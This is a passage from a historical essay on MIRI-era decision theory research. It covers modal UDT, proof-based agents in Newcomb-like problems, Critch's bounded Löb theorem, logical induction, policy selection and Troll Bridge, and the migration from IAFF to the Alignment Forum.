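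A contributor who worked for MIRI while studying for a master's degree in AI replied that safe AI must be easier to design with unlimited computing power than without it, and that if nobody could solve the easier problem, there wasn't much to say about the harder one. The contributor added that Turing had worked out the basics of computer science before general-purpose computers existed. The critic answered that Babbage had designed such a machine nearly a century before Turing. The two agreed that practical considerations should inform much of safety research, and the contributor thought a small experiment in teaching values to a recommendation engine would be on topic, but knew of no good way to produce partial solutions in case AI arrived early. Another reader called the critic's timeline delusional and put the median date near 2070. The critic's shorter estimate now looks much better.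 The objection about computing power also applies to all the agents in this section, which assume an oracle for provability.

Other complaints were practical. Several productive researchers at Oxford had no Facebook account to log in with. LaVictoire agreed that a Google login was a priority, but MIRI had little developer time. One newcomer found that a link had become public but their own replies beneath it were still hidden. These obstacles were small, but few people worked in the field. A stranger on LessWrong had found the mistake in Slepnev's eight-step argument of 2011, and on IAFF such a comment would have been hidden from the public until two members approved it.

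The members did reply to newcomers, and expected rigor from them. Fallenstein advised one newcomer to turn an argument about "logical expectations" into a fully specified model, so that people could prove what the agent does. Otherwise, they might not notice that a result needed an extra assumption, such as that the problem is fair. The newcomer agreed. Modal UDT was the forum's main example of a fully specified model.

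### Modal UDT

Slepnev's post rewrites the oracle agent of December 2011 as formulas of GL, the provability logic that Barasz and colleagues had used for their modal agents. Each possible action and outcome gets a formula, and exactly one formula of each kind is true. Fallenstein soon gave a simpler, equivalent version. With the outcomes numbered from best to worst, the agent in this version works as follows.

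1. Start with the best outcome.
2. Go through the actions in a fixed order. If PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome", take the action and stop.
3. If no action passes, move to the next-best outcome and repeat step 2.
4. If no action provably leads to any outcome, take a default action.

The agent's formulas may mention the world only inside boxes, because an agent can't run the world that contains it and has to reason about the world's code instead. The world can run the agent, so its formulas may mention the agent outside boxes. Under these conditions, the modal fixed-point theorem guarantees that every pairing of an agent with a world has exactly one result.

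This procedure has no chicken rule, and Slepnev commented that "I can't remember why we needed it anymore". Demski pointed out that the rule is still implicit. If PA proved that the agent won't take some action, PA could also prove that the action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then take this action, or another that provably leads to the best outcome. The search order therefore mostly replaces the chicken rule, as in Benson-Tilsen's theorem about agents that try the highest payoff first.

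Slepnev had written that the design makes spurious counterfactuals unprovable. Fallenstein found an exception. Suppose an agent choosing between $5 and $10 considers the $10 first. It proves that taking the $10 yields $10, the best outcome. PA can therefore prove that the agent takes the $10, so it can also prove that taking the $5 yields $10. This counterfactual is spurious but harmless, since the agent gets the best outcome anyway. The corrected claim is that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals. LaVictoire remarked that only the "malignant" spurious counterfactuals need eliminating.

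### Newcomb's problem on the chain of worlds

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the agent, so the opaque box is full if and only if the agent takes only that box. The outcomes, from best to worst, are $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and nothing. The agent first considers taking one box, then considers taking both.

1. *"If I take one box, I get $1,001,000."* Nobody can get this sum from a predictor who is always right, so PA can prove the statement only if it proves that the agent won't take one box. But the agent would then take one box, and PA would have proved something false.
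2. *"If I take both boxes, I get $1,001,000."* PA can't prove this either, for the same reason.
3. *"If I take one box, I get $1,000,000."* This follows from the description of the world, so the agent takes one box.

The chain of worlds, where a statement counts as provable if it holds at every lower world, gives the same answer mechanically.

| World | Is statement 1 provable? | Is statement 2 provable? | Agent's action |
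|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | one box |
| 1 | no | yes | both boxes |
| 2 | no | no | one box |
| 3 | no | no | one box |

At world 1, statement 2 counts as provable because the agent takes one box at world 0, which makes the condition "if I take both boxes" false there. From world 2 onwards, the agent takes one box at every world, so it really does take one box and gets the million. The agent can't prove in PA that it takes one box, because PA proves only what holds at every world, and at world 1 the agent takes both boxes.

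### Evil problems and the optimality theorem

Slepnev had hoped since 2010 that an agent of this kind would do well on every fair problem. Fallenstein formally defined a problem as fair if GL proves that two agents get the same outcome whenever they take the same action. A problem always meets this definition if the agent's action appears only outside boxes in the world's formulas, as in the version of Newcomb's problem above.

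A LessWrong user called drnickbone had argued that every decision theory fails on some fair problem, and Fallenstein turned the argument into a proof about modal agents. For any modal decision theory T, there is a problem that pays an agent $5 for doing what T would do in that same problem and $10 for doing anything else. The fixed-point theorem makes this self-reference possible. T always gets $5, while a program that always takes some other action gets $10. The problem is fair because T's action is fixed, so the payoff for each action is fixed too. Fallenstein called such problems "evil".

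Let T be modal UDT with two actions. PA can prove that T gets $5 whatever it does, so the $10 is unattainable for T, as the $1,001,000 was in Newcomb's problem. The table is also the same, with action 1 at world 0, action 2 at world 1, and action 1 at every later world. T therefore takes action 1, and action 2 pays $10.

The next day, Fallenstein posted a theorem that seems to contradict this. For every provably fair problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get if it searches for proofs in PA+φ, which is PA with φ as an extra axiom. The sentence φ lists the outcome of every action in that problem. GL can describe such a search because PA+φ proves a statement X exactly when PA proves φ → X.

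- *The agent will stop at the best action if it hasn't stopped earlier.* Let a be the first action that leads to the best attainable outcome. From φ and the fairness of the problem, the agent can prove that taking a yields this outcome.
- *It can't stop earlier.* If it did, it would have proved that some other action yields a better outcome, or an equally good one sooner in the order, and would take that action. Since PA+φ is sound, the action would really have that result. But no action yields a better outcome, and a is the first that yields this one.

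The two results are compatible because any given agent fails some fair problem, but modal UDT can solve that problem if it is given axioms chosen for it. In the example with $5 and $10, an agent with the axiom "action 1 pays $5 and action 2 pays $10" takes action 2 and gets $10. It succeeds because the world compares its action with that of plain modal UDT, which lacks the axiom. The stronger agent has its own evil problem, which an agent with another axiom can solve, and so on.

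The first version of the theorem is weaker than it sounds, since φ more or less supplies the answers. Christiano suggested a better version, in which modal UDT does at least as well as any rival modal theory on a fair problem if modal UDT's proof system can prove what the rival does there and what it gets. Fallenstein and Herreshoff then removed the need for special axioms, as LaVictoire reported in a comment on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*. The relevant formulas all settle at some world n on the chain, so PA+n, which adds only consistency axioms, is enough. PA+2 is enough for the evil problem above, because plain modal UDT's action settles at world 2. The argument at first relied on a folk theorem thought to be unpublished, which turned out to be in George Boolos's textbook on provability logic.

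With PA+n, nobody has to tell the agent the payoffs, which makes the theorem much more interesting. But someone still has to choose n, and any fixed n has its own evil problem. The theorem shows that modal UDT fails on fair problems only for lack of proving power, though it doesn't describe an agent that knows how much it needs.

### Predictors that look for proofs

LaVictoire and Herreshoff found that the result doesn't extend to worlds that use proofs to predict the agent instead of running it. They described two worlds where the agent chooses between a and b. One gives the good outcome if and only if PA proves that the agent takes a, and the other if and only if PA proves that the agent takes b. A program that always takes a succeeds in the first world, and one that always takes b succeeds in the second, but no modal decision theory can succeed in both.

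The reason is the same as for FairBot and UnfairBot. A modal theory takes the same action at world 0 in every problem, so PA can't prove both that it takes a in the first problem and that it takes b in the second.

A small change to Newcomb's problem causes trouble similar to that in these two worlds, which some might call artificial. In the changed version, the predictor fills the opaque box if and only if PA proves that the agent will take one box. A program that always takes one box gets the million. Modal UDT takes one box at world 0. The condition that it takes both boxes is again false there, so at world 1 it counts as provable that taking both yields $1,001,000, and the agent takes both. PA then can't prove that the agent takes one box, so the opaque box stays empty. Using PA+n for the agent's own search doesn't help, because the agent then takes one box at worlds 0 to n and both boxes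 at world n + 1.

This isn't a fair problem in Fallenstein's sense, since the payoff depends on what PA can prove about the agent as well as on what the agent does. But UDT was invented to deal with predictors who reason about an agent's code, and this case has much in common with ASP. LaVictoire was unhappy with the name "modal UDT" because the agent fails at something that updateless decision theory ought to do, but the name had already caught on.

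One proposed improvement was "escalating" modal UDT, in which each proof search uses a stronger system than the one before, so that later searches can assume the consistency of the earlier systems. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that a constant agent can still outperform this version when the environment predicts by proof, and that a proof system much stronger than PA may fail to predict what a modal UDT agent does.

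### What another action would have led to

The optimality theorem compares what modal UDT gets with what other agents would have got in the same place. Fallenstein thought it more important to know whether *this* agent would have got more by acting differently. In Fallenstein's *Third-person counterfactuals*, the first comparison uses "physical" counterfactuals and the second uses logical ones. Easwaran, Fallenstein and Soares had discussed both kinds in 2014, on the first morning of Easwaran's two-day visit to MIRI, and chosen the physical kind because it was easier to reason about. To their surprise, they very quickly proved the first version of the theorem, for proofs of limited length.

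Soares had already tried handling logical counterfactuals by using UDT as an external procedure that takes the code of an agent and a world and outputs what the agent should have done. The procedure sometimes gives a wrong answer without any sign of error. In one of Soares's examples, an agent has three possible actions but always takes the third. PA proves that the agent doesn't take the first, so PA also proves that taking the first would have led to any given outcome.

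Fallenstein's definition detects this. An action *leads to* an outcome if PA proves that the action implies the outcome and does *not* prove that the agent won't take the action. An outside judge who applies this to each action finds one of three things:

- PA proves exactly one outcome for the action, so the action leads to that outcome.
- PA proves that the agent won't take the action. There are "not enough counterfactuals", and the judge gives no answer.
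- PA doesn't rule out the action but proves no outcome for it. The counterfactuals are "ambiguous", and again there is no answer.

If every action leads to some outcome, modal UDT takes an action that leads to the best outcome. This follows almost directly from its search order, and Fallenstein called the result "rather trivial". The definition was useful mainly because it did not have to give an answer in every case.

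Fallenstein then produced a case in which it does answer, and gets the answer wrong. Action 2 pays $5. Action 1 pays $10, unless PA proves that the agent won't take action 1, in which case it pays nothing. (The dollar amounts are only for illustration, and any three ranked outcomes will do.) PA is sound, so if an agent really takes action 1, PA has no proof that it won't, and the agent gets $10. Modal UDT takes action 2, as the chain of worlds shows:

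| World | Does PA prove that the agent won't take action 1? | Agent's action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 1 | $0 |
| 1 | no | 2 | $5 |
| 2 and above | no | 2 | $5 |

At world 0 everything is provable, including "action 1 pays $10", so the agent takes action 1. But "the agent won't take action 1" is also provable there, so the agent gets nothing. The agent didn't take action 2 at world 0, so "action 2 pays $10" counts as provable at world 1, and the agent takes action 2 there. At world 2 neither action provably pays $10, so the agent takes action 2 for the $5.

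World 0 is the only one where the agent takes action 1, and action 1 pays nothing there. So PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets $0". PA doesn't rule out either action, so by Fallenstein's definition action 1 leads to $0, action 2 leads to $5, and the agent has chosen well. Fallenstein proves the same result using Löb's theorem.

The implicit chicken rule causes the problem. Under this rule, the agent takes an action in worlds where PA "proves" that it won't, so PA can't rule the action out. All the evidence about the action's consequences then comes from those worlds, which may be nothing like the real one.

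Fallenstein considered whether this matters, given that every agent already fails on its own evil problem. An agent using PA+1 takes action 1 here and gets $10, although a similar problem that refers to PA+1 defeats it too. Fallenstein thought the new case was worse. If an agent facing its evil problem had acted differently, the world would have compared the new action with that same action and still paid only $5, so the agent's logical counterfactuals are right. A world that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise can also defeat modal UDT, but there PA can't prove what either action leads to, which is at least a sign of trouble. The new case has no such sign, even though the agent could have had $10. That seems to me the most damaging result of this period, because proof search was supposed to replace logical counterfactuals with something precise, and here its precise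 answer is wrong.

### Four notations for one agent

By 2015 this family of agents had been written in four notations, which Slepnev compared in his slides on logical counterfactuals. The slides are from a talk he gave at a conference in Cambridge in May, probably in 2015, since they already cover the GL version. He gave much the same talk at a LessWrong meetup in Tel Aviv. Most of the discussion under the recording, *Vladimir Slepnev talks about logical counterfactuals*, is about a different puzzle that he brought up at the end.

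| Notation | First used | What it can express | Is there a general method for finding the agent's action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a limit on proof length | 2010 | Ordinary programs, including agents and predictors with limited computing power | No, though a particular search can in principle run to its end |
| Programs with a halting oracle | 2011 | The same worlds with no limit on reasoning | No |
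| Sentences of PA | 2012 | Anything that arithmetic can state | No |
| Formulas of GL | 2014 | Finitely many actions and outcomes, which depend only on each other and on what is provable | Yes |

According to the slides, oracle programs are equivalent to sentences of PA, and programs with a fixed limit are nearly equivalent. GL is equivalent to the PA approach because of a theorem by Robert Solovay, by which GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence of arithmetic with that form. This equivalence covers only what can be expressed in GL. A world that pays $10 if Goldbach's conjecture is true is easy to describe in PA, but GL has no symbols for even numbers or primes. The number of steps in a proof can't be expressed in GL either, so ASP, which depends on the agent having more time than the predictor, has no exact counterpart there. The advantage of GL is that a computer can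 always work out what the agent does.

GL can handle some forms of chance. The slides adapt a puzzle by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein about an absent-minded driver. To get home, the driver must go straight on at the first of two identical intersections and turn off at the second, but can't remember which one he has reached. He sees a coin toss at each intersection and may respond differently to heads and tails. Slepnev writes one sentence for each of the four possible pairs of tosses, stating whether the driver gets home. The agent first looks for a policy that provably succeeds in all four cases, then in three, and so on. The best policies it can find are to go straight on after heads and turn off after tails, or the reverse. Each succeeds in one case out of four.

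Slepnev's definition describes a procedure, and Fallenstein had to think about how it could be written as a GL formula. Fallenstein wrote *From halting oracles to modal logic* for others with the same difficulty. The method is to list every possible set of answers the oracle might give, note which action the program takes for each set, and join the cases for each action with "or". Slepnev's procedure asks about every pair of an action and an outcome, so Newcomb's problem, with two actions and four outcomes, requires 8 questions and has 256 sets of answers. Fallenstein's version, which stops at the first success, gives much shorter formulas.

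### Software and teaching material

According to Fallenstein's primer, deciding whether GL proves a formula is PSPACE-complete, so the known methods can take impractically long on large formulas. Barasz and Herreshoff's Haskell program had handled matches between modal agents efficiently, but Fallenstein didn't know whether its techniques would work for UDT. In February 2015 Fallenstein and Soares successfully extended the program to calculate what modal UDT does in a given decision problem. Once an agent has a definite world to act in, the formulas contain no unknown letters, and the program only has to fill in one chain of worlds, which takes time polynomial in the size of the problem. The two had written the code quickly, so Fallenstein didn't guarantee that it was correct and asked others to check it.

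LaVictoire's introduction to Löb's theorem, which MIRI announced in 2015, was the main attempt to bring in new people. Ten of its 27 pages cover provability logic and modal UDT. In March 2015 LaVictoire also posted a guide to the forum's work on UDT, which described each post in a sentence or two and listed the expository ones first. Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor, another MIRI researcher, wrote guides to other topics. Newcomers now had an introduction, a reading list and a program for checking examples, none of which had existed when outsiders were trying to follow the mailing list's arguments.

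It is harder to tell how many people used them. Fallenstein ended the tutorial on oracles by wondering whether it would be "helpful or interesting to anybody", and got a few short replies from people already working on the subject. Forum members did keep using the program. A commenter on *A closer look at modal bargaining agents* proposed a new variant of modal UDT and mentioned not having tried it in the "model checker" yet. In 2022, in *Algorithmic formalization of FDT*, a LessWrong reader asked why people had to argue about what functional decision theory (FDT), a later relative of UDT, would recommend. The reader said nobody asks a human what a chess program would do, because you can run the program. Taylor replied with a link to the Haskell implementation of modal UDT, but explained that FDT is a family of theories and modal UDT is one specific algorithm.

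## 2016 to 2018: limits on proof length and the move to probabilities

By the end of 2015, agents based on provability had two weaknesses that more work on GL wouldn't fix. The oracle agent and the modal agents depend on proofs of any length, so no computer can run them as defined. They also act only on what a formal system proves. An agent that has good reason to expect $10 from an action, but no proof, can't weigh that action against a proved $5. In 2016 MIRI researchers published a result on each weakness. Andrew Critch showed that agents can still cooperate through Löb's theorem when the length of their proofs is limited. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, including Critch, worked out how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and people working on decision theory on the forum soon turned to their framework.

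### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Slepnev's programs of 2010 had length limits, but arguments about them needed a version of Löb's theorem for short proofs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved one. Critch measures proofs in characters, since a three-line proof might contain a line too long for any computer to store. The proof system can be PA with binary numerals and abbreviations. Write □[n]X for "X has a proof of at most n characters". Proofs about proofs cost extra, so let E(n) be a length that is always enough for proving □[n]X when X has a proof of n characters. The theorem then runs:

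> Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. If PA proves "for every k, □[f(k)]p(k) → p(k)", then there is a number K such that PA proves "for every k > K, p(k)".

The logarithm appears because writing k down takes about log k binary digits. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in real theorem provers, in which case f only has to grow faster than log k.

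The proof follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem while tracking proof length in characters. It uses a function g that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that f grows faster than E(g(k)). A version of the diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ(k) that PA proves equivalent to □[g(k)]ψ(k) → p(k).

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters.
2. Then PA can prove that it has one, in at most E(g(k)) characters.
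3. Together with the definition of ψ, these two proofs yield a proof of p(k). Its length is at most g(k), plus a little more than E(g(k)), plus a multiple of log k. For large k this is less than f(k).
4. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) follows. So for large k, □[g(k)]ψ(k) → p(k), which is equivalent to ψ(k).
5. Steps 1 to 4 form one general proof of fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds only a multiple of log k characters, so for large enough k, ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. By step 4, p(k) follows.

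FairBot with limit k cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. Let p(k) state that two copies with limit k cooperate with each other. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both copies find it and cooperate, so PA proves □[k]p(k) → p(k). Here f(k) is k, which grows much faster than log k, so the copies cooperate whenever k is large enough. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about this match. Most expected each program to wait for the other until both searches reached their limits and both programs defected, and those who predicted cooperation gave invalid reasons.

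The result also covers programs that two people write independently. Each program must provably cooperate whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates, and it must search for longer proofs against opponents with longer code. If E is proportional to proof length, adding 7ℓ² characters to the proof-length limit is enough against an opponent whose code has ℓ characters. Any two such programs cooperate once both their limits are high enough.

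Critch saw this as a challenge to CDT, for much the same reason as the twin prisoner's dilemma. Neither FairBot's move affects the other's, so CDT favours defecting. But no program can defect against a FairBot that cooperates.

The theorem gives no estimate of K. A program with a length limit can also still be too slow to be practical, since an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 strings of 100 characters to check. The programmer could give the program the right proof, which is short. But a program that checks only that proof no longer meets Critch's condition, which requires it to respond to any proof within its limit.

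The new FairBot also keeps the old one's faults. It cooperates with CooperateBot and doesn't compare payoffs. Critch expected other modal agents, and perhaps all the theorems of GL, to have counterparts with length limits, but left them for later work. Christiano's belief that such a theorem should exist had strongly influenced Critch's decision to look for one. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a version of Critch's paper in 2019, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites that version.

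### A market in mathematical statements

An agent with a limit on proof length still needs proofs, and nobody knew how to write the "mathematical intuition subroutine" that Dai had wanted in 2009. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation.

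*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents on day n means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 50% that day. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences, which on day n might contain everything that PA can prove in n characters.

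The traders are programs that, on each day n, read the prices and choose what to buy and sell, using computing time at most polynomial in n. A trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false to sentences that fits the theorems proved so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

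If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, for example, a trader could buy one share a day. Once the theorem prover had proved the sentence, each new share would bring a sure profit of 50 cents. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose PA proves "X or Y" but neither X nor Y separately, and a share in X costs 20 cents and a share in Y costs 30. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and must be worth at least $10.

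Self-reference could prevent this market from settling on a price. For example, the sentence "This sentence's price is below 50 cents" is true if its price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy it. At 50 cents or more, it is false, so they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must then do neither at some price in between, so the market can settle. With this condition, they prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem prover of this kind.

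The main benefit is that the prices become accurate before the proofs are found. Suppose a simple program generates a list of theorems that become rapidly harder to prove, the first taking a day, the next ten days and the next a hundred. The inductor eventually assigns the nth theorem a probability near 1 by day n, long before the proof is found, because otherwise a trader could keep buying underpriced shares and waiting. If nobody can efficiently predict the digits of π, the inductor learns to give "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%. A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), lists twelve properties that people had wanted from such a reasoner. Garrabrant and his colleagues had designed the inductor to have only two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and the other ten followed.

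Garrabrant and colleagues didn't intend anyone to run their algorithm, which has an "abysmal runtime", and nobody can calculate how long it takes to reach good beliefs. They also described it as "not a decision-making algorithm", and the problem of logical counterfactuals was still open. Once the theorem prover refutes a statement, the inductor's probability for it goes to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues thought the inductor's earlier beliefs about what would follow from the statement were probably reasonable, but they could not guarantee it.

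### Five and ten again

The simplest way to build an agent on an inductor is to use EDT. The agent uses the inductor to estimate the expected payoff given each action, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Garrabrant (2017) showed in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that this agent can fail to choose $10 over $5, however long it runs.

Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that taking the $5 yields $5 and that taking the $10 yields nothing. These bets set the prices, which the agent believes, so it takes the $5. The trader loses nothing, because its first bet was accurate and its second, which was conditional on the agent taking the $10, is void. It can do the same every day. This is a spurious counterfactual with prices in place of proofs. A reader of Slepnev's August 2010 post had described almost the same failure in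 Dai's intuition module.

Garrabrant considered adding exploration. If the inductor gives an action a probability below some small ε, the agent takes that action, much as under the chicken rule. The trader then loses money whenever the agent explores, and the agent learns to take the $10 nearly all the time. One reader hoped to avoid exploration by funding rival traders to bet that every action had some chance of being taken. Sam Eisenstat, who worked on these problems with Garrabrant and Demski, replied that the bad trader loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the action.

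Exploration is dangerous if one of the actions is disastrous. A commenter on *Open Problems Regarding Counterfactuals*, an introduction to the subject from IAFF, pointed out that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, has the same problem. Garrabrant was more worried that an action can have different results when the agent takes it to explore than when the agent chooses it. Suppose the agent receives the amount it takes, plus $100 multiplied by the probability its inductor had given to its taking the $5. An agent that reliably took the $5 would get about $105. But the inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so the probability is the same whichever amount the agent takes in an experiment, and the $10 appears to be worth $5 more. The agent learns to take the $10 and gets little more than $10.

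Slepnev commented that agents with a halting oracle don't need the chicken rule, so this problem seemed to come from the approximation rather than the ideal. Eisenstat agreed that ideas from provability could fix the simple choice between $5 and $10. If the inductor gives probability 1 to everything already proved and respects the simple logical relations between sentences, the agent takes the $10. But inductors were meant for cases where the agent can't prove what its actions lead to, and Eisenstat expected those cases to need new ideas. The ideal also had flaws, since Fallenstein had found a problem in which modal UDT proves the wrong consequence for an action.

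Garrabrant's other obstacle is a version of counterfactual mugging. The agent knows a bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a powerful predictor doesn't know it. The agent takes $5 or $10. If b is 1, it also gets $100 if the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 had b been 0. With an accurate predictor, the payoffs are:

| Policy | b = 0 | b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
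| Always take the $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Take the $5 if b = 0, and the $10 if b = 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

The agent always takes the $10. When b is 0, the prediction makes no difference to its payoff, and when b is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done if b had been 0. Before learning b, it would want to commit to the better policy. UDT would choose that policy by going back to its starting beliefs. But an inductor's early prices are crude guesses made with little computation, and nobody knew how to use them as starting beliefs.

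### Letting an early stage choose

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, used the early prices anyway. To decide on day n, the agent uses the inductor's prices from a much earlier day, f(n), to estimate how well each policy on a list would do, and picks the best. A policy is a program that receives the prices of day n and returns an action, so the agent chooses how to use later knowledge before it has that knowledge. Occasional exploration gives the inductor evidence about each policy.

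ASP was the version of Newcomb's problem in which extra computing power hurt the agent. In Demski's version, the agent can run its inductor for longer than the predictor can, but it chooses its policy with so little computation that the predictor can simulate the choice. At stage f(n), the agent doesn't yet know what the predictor will do, but it expects the predictor to respond to the policy. It therefore picks a policy of taking only the opaque box, and the predictor fills that box. By day n, the agent can see exactly what the predictor has done, but it still follows the policy. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take only that box, the agent may choose to do so with a probability just above 95%.

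An agent using the method also pays in counterfactual mugging when the coin is a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of π is even, as long as the early stage can't calculate it. The agent refuses to pay in Evidential Blackmail, since no policy changes the chance of a scandal. For the prisoner's dilemma, Demski could only suggest a plausible outcome, in which each agent cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from the other. That isn't an equilibrium, because either agent could gain by cooperating slightly less.

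Whether the method works depends on f, which sets the early stage. If that stage comes too late, its prices already reflect the digit of π or the predictor's move, and if it comes too early, they are close to nonsense. Demski had no principled way to choose f and called the method "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight", though it solved more problems at once than any other trick available. One reader suggested using a still earlier stage to choose f. A later commenter replied that this only moves the problem, because nobody can say in general which information an agent should ignore without having already thought about that information. This is a convincing objection to any universal rule for f, but some rules may still work well in the situations that real agents meet.

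Policy selection also fails on a problem called Troll Bridge, which Demski credited mainly to Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring. Crossing deliberately is safe. Demski sketched an argument that the agent nevertheless learns not to cross:

1. Suppose PA proves that if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Either it is exploring, or its prices favour crossing.
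3. Given the proof, the prices of a sufficiently advanced inductor don't favour crossing. So the agent is exploring, and the bridge blows up.
4. So if PA proves that crossing blows up the bridge, then crossing does blow it up. PA can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing blows up the bridge.

From then on the agent crosses only when it explores, and each time the bridge blows up as expected. Exploration was supposed to correct false beliefs about untaken actions, but here it confirms one. A smaller f only delays the failure, because the early stage eventually finds the proof as long as f keeps growing. Demski hadn't checked every step. One commenter distrusted the argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the money wanted to cross. Demski expected that trader to be ruined as soon as the theorem prover reached the result, but agreed that someone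 should check.

Demski concluded more generally that an agent inside a decision problem can evaluate logical counterfactuals only by going back to a stage where it knew less and asking what seemed to follow from each policy then. Different stages give different answers, and on this view none of them is the single correct counterfactual. That amounts to giving up on the definition that Slepnev, Nesov and Fallenstein had been looking for. It also leaves open how an agent could keep thinking about which policy to use, since policy selection locks in the early choice.

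A reader thought the method was very close to Dai's UDT2. Demski replied that policy selection had a precise definition and UDT2 didn't, but he couldn't name a problem that only policy selection would get right. Dai had already made a similar remark on IAFF. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, a November 2016 comment on the post *Updatelessness and Son of X* called its proposal the "obvious" next step for UDT and said that Dai and others had suggested similar things before.

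### From IAFF to the Alignment Forum

Many of the people who moved the subject to inductors had worked on provability first. Benson-Tilsen had proved the theorem about search order, Soares had helped extend the modal UDT software, and both co-wrote *Logical Induction*, as did Critch and Taylor. Demski had commented on Slepnev's first modal UDT post. But Garrabrant and Demski now wrote the main posts on decision theory, often using Eisenstat's ideas, while Slepnev and Dai appeared mostly in the comments. Work on the old problems continued after the notation fell out of use. MIRI's *October 2018 Newsletter* (2018) lists six recent posts. None has GL or modal agents in its title, but one is *EDT Solves 5-and-10 With Conditional Oracles*.

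By then the forum was about to close. LessWrong's developers had launched a beta version of its replacement, the Alignment Forum, on 10 July 2018. Their post *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* explains that the old site was difficult to maintain and made it hard to bring in new researchers. They also wanted a wider scope, since they regarded agent foundations, the kind of theory that IAFF had published, as "one particular paradigm" in alignment research. Work on decision theory, which had moved from LessWrong to a separate site in 2014, now appeared alongside every other approach to alignment.

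The new forum officially opened on 29 October. In MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), the developers said that IAFF would shut down over the following weeks. They had worked with MIRI to import all of IAFF's content and forward the old addresses to the new site, and they emailed contributors about how to import their work. Documents that IAFF members had stored elsewhere could still be lost. A reader commenting under the imported copy of *Open Problems Regarding Counterfactuals* reports that the link to the document no longer works and asks for a new copy.

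## Reception in philosophy and game theory, 2014 to 2026

Outside the forums, game theorists found in this work a new answer to a question they had been studying since the 1980s, and researchers still build on it in 2026. Philosophers mostly encountered the ideas through functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares presented in 2017 without proof search, and most who commented were critical.

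A game theorist can accept cooperation by proof without changing their view of rational choice. In a game between programs, each player picks a program before the programs read each other, so the pick has an ordinary causal effect on what the opponent's program does. A proponent of CDT therefore has good reason to submit FairBot against another FairBot, because FairBot defects against any program that defects against it. UDT and FDT are harder to accept because they require an agent to act on logical counterfactuals, and philosophers asked what these mean and why they should matter to a choice.

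### Counterpossibles in Berlin, self-prediction in Cambridge

Logical counterfactuals are what philosophers call counterpossibles, which are conditionals with an impossible premise. Soares and Fallenstein presented two ways of evaluating logical counterfactuals at an AI conference in Berlin in July 2015.

The graph-based method adapts CDT by adding a node for the agent's algorithm to the graph of causes and effects, with arrows to everything that depends on the algorithm. It evaluates an action by setting that node to the action. Suppose the other player in a prisoner's dilemma does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. This calculation requires someone to have drawn the arrow from the agent's algorithm to the opponent.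 Soares and Fallenstein had no general rule for finding such arrows when the opponent's code is in another programming language, or for deciding how a change in one algorithm affects others that merely correlate with it.

The proof-based method, which is the search that modal UDT carries out, needs no graph, but it can't handle the 80% opponent because neither action provably leads to a single payoff. Soares and Fallenstein weren't sure that logical implication was the right basis for counterpossibles, or even that a satisfactory general method exists. They quoted the philosopher Daniel Cohen's view that the problem "remains very near the center of philosophy". But Cohen's essay is the only work on counterpossibles among their fourteen references, so a specialist would have found little engagement with existing research.

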